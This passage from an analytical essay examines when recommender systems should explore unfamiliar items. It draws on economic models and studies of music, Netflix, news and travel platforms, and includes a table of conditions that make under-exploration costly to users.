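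In this model, a moderate amount of random error in the platform's predictions raises long-run welfare, because it gives unfamiliar styles repeated chances and gives listeners a break from their favourites. Too much error hurts, because the recommendations no longer reflect what the platform has learned. Random error is also a crude remedy, and Knight suggests more direct ones: judging recommendations over longer periods, tracking how familiar each listener is with a style, and committing to more exploration than looks best in the short run.

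The model uses no data on real listeners, and two studies of real services suggest caution about random recommendations. *Playing to the Algorithm* (Schnidman, 2025) estimates a model of how listeners, Spotify and music companies behave. Under its estimates, if Spotify's recommendations were random, companies would release fewer songs and consumer welfare would fall by 4%. This fits Knight's warning about excessive randomness, although the mechanism is different.

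*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) describes an experiment with 8.5 million Netflix users. Better recommendations raised engagement and moved viewing from a few very popular titles to a larger number of moderately popular ones. More accurate predictions therefore don't necessarily narrow what people watch, though the experiment doesn't test how their tastes develop over many years.

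If exposure changes tastes, it becomes less clear what counts as a benefit. Knight's measure is total enjoyment over time, so learning to love hip-hop is a gain. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, instead assume that people enjoy content but want to keep their original opinions. An opinion lies between −1 and 1, and after each click it becomes

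a × original opinion + b × current opinion + (1 − a − b) × recommendation.

Suppose a is 0.3, b is 0.2, and someone who strongly opposes a policy (−1) keeps clicking on articles that strongly support it (+1). Her opinion settles at +0.25, which is mildly in favour. If she gradually stops clicking, it returns to −1. She can also keep some of the enjoyment by cutting back just enough to hold her opinion within a distance she accepts.

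In the paper's numerical experiments, the platform tries a random recommendation at regular intervals and otherwise repeats whatever has received the best response. If it tries an article while the user is deliberately not clicking, it records a reward of zero, no matter how well the article would have suited her. People who avoid clicking to protect themselves from a feed's influence can therefore make the platform's estimates of what they like less accurate.

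Neither measure of welfare fits every case. Few people would say a feed harmed someone by leading her to enjoy a new kind of music, but many would object if it changed her politics or gave her a taste for gambling videos, even if she was later content. Engagement can't show whether such a change harmed her. In the simulations in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022), engagement can rise simply because people come to like what they see repeatedly.

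A company may also gain from keeping its customers' tastes narrow. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models a consumer who learns what she likes only by trying things, and a provider that can speed up or slow down that learning by choosing which combinations to offer. Depending on its incentives, the provider may prefer that she never finds out what else she would like.

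### Where too little exploration does the most harm

The table lists six conditions that make under-exploration more harmful to users.

| Condition | Why the harm is greater |
|---|---|
| Tastes and items last | A wrongly rejected item would have stayed useful for a long time. |
| Many recommendations lie ahead | The cost of a test is limited, while the benefit grows with every later use. In the woodworking example, the test pays if more than about 170 viewers follow. |
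| Findings transfer across users | One person's reaction can improve recommendations for thousands, a gain that she has no reason to count. |
| There is little unintended exploration | Differences between users, random variety and discoveries elsewhere are unlikely to correct the mistake. |
| Trials are cheap | By refusing to test, the platform spares its users very little. |
| Feedback tracks welfare | The platform would use what it learned to serve people better, not just to hold their attention. |

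A music service meets most of these conditions. A subscriber may play thousands of songs a year, and she loses a few seconds if she skips a bad one. Much of what the service learns about a song from her also applies to listeners with similar tastes. Feedback is the weak point, because she may skip a song on first hearing mainly because it is unfamiliar, even if she would come to like it. The service could play an unfamiliar style several times over a few months, then check whether she starts choosing it herself. Friends, films and concerts also introduce people to new music, but they help less when someone's friends all listen to the same things.

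The value of testing a breaking news story depends on how many readers are still to come, even though the result may be useless by tomorrow. If the numbers were the same as for the woodworking clip, a national site expecting 200,000 more readers could easily gain more than it lost by testing a story on 100 of them, while a local paper expecting 150 could not. Tests can also harm readers, as when one pushes an evacuation order down the page, and clicks are a poor measure of whether readers are well informed. A news site therefore has more to gain from testing different headlines for the same accurate report, or from learning on quiet days which subjects a reader follows.

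Testing a visitor's tastes does her little good on a travel site that most people use once a year, and the site would do better to ask what she wants. Testing hotels can be more useful, because a good small hotel may stay good for years and thousands of later guests could benefit if the site discovered it. But few visitors will be back soon, so a site that competes for their bookings has little reason to recommend a hotel it is unsure about.

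A bad hotel can ruin a holiday, so the site should keep the risk small. It could list an unproven hotel third, tell users that few guests have reviewed it, and offer a discount. Some exploration also happens without the site promoting unproven hotels, because in high season the popular hotels are full and travellers have to try the others.
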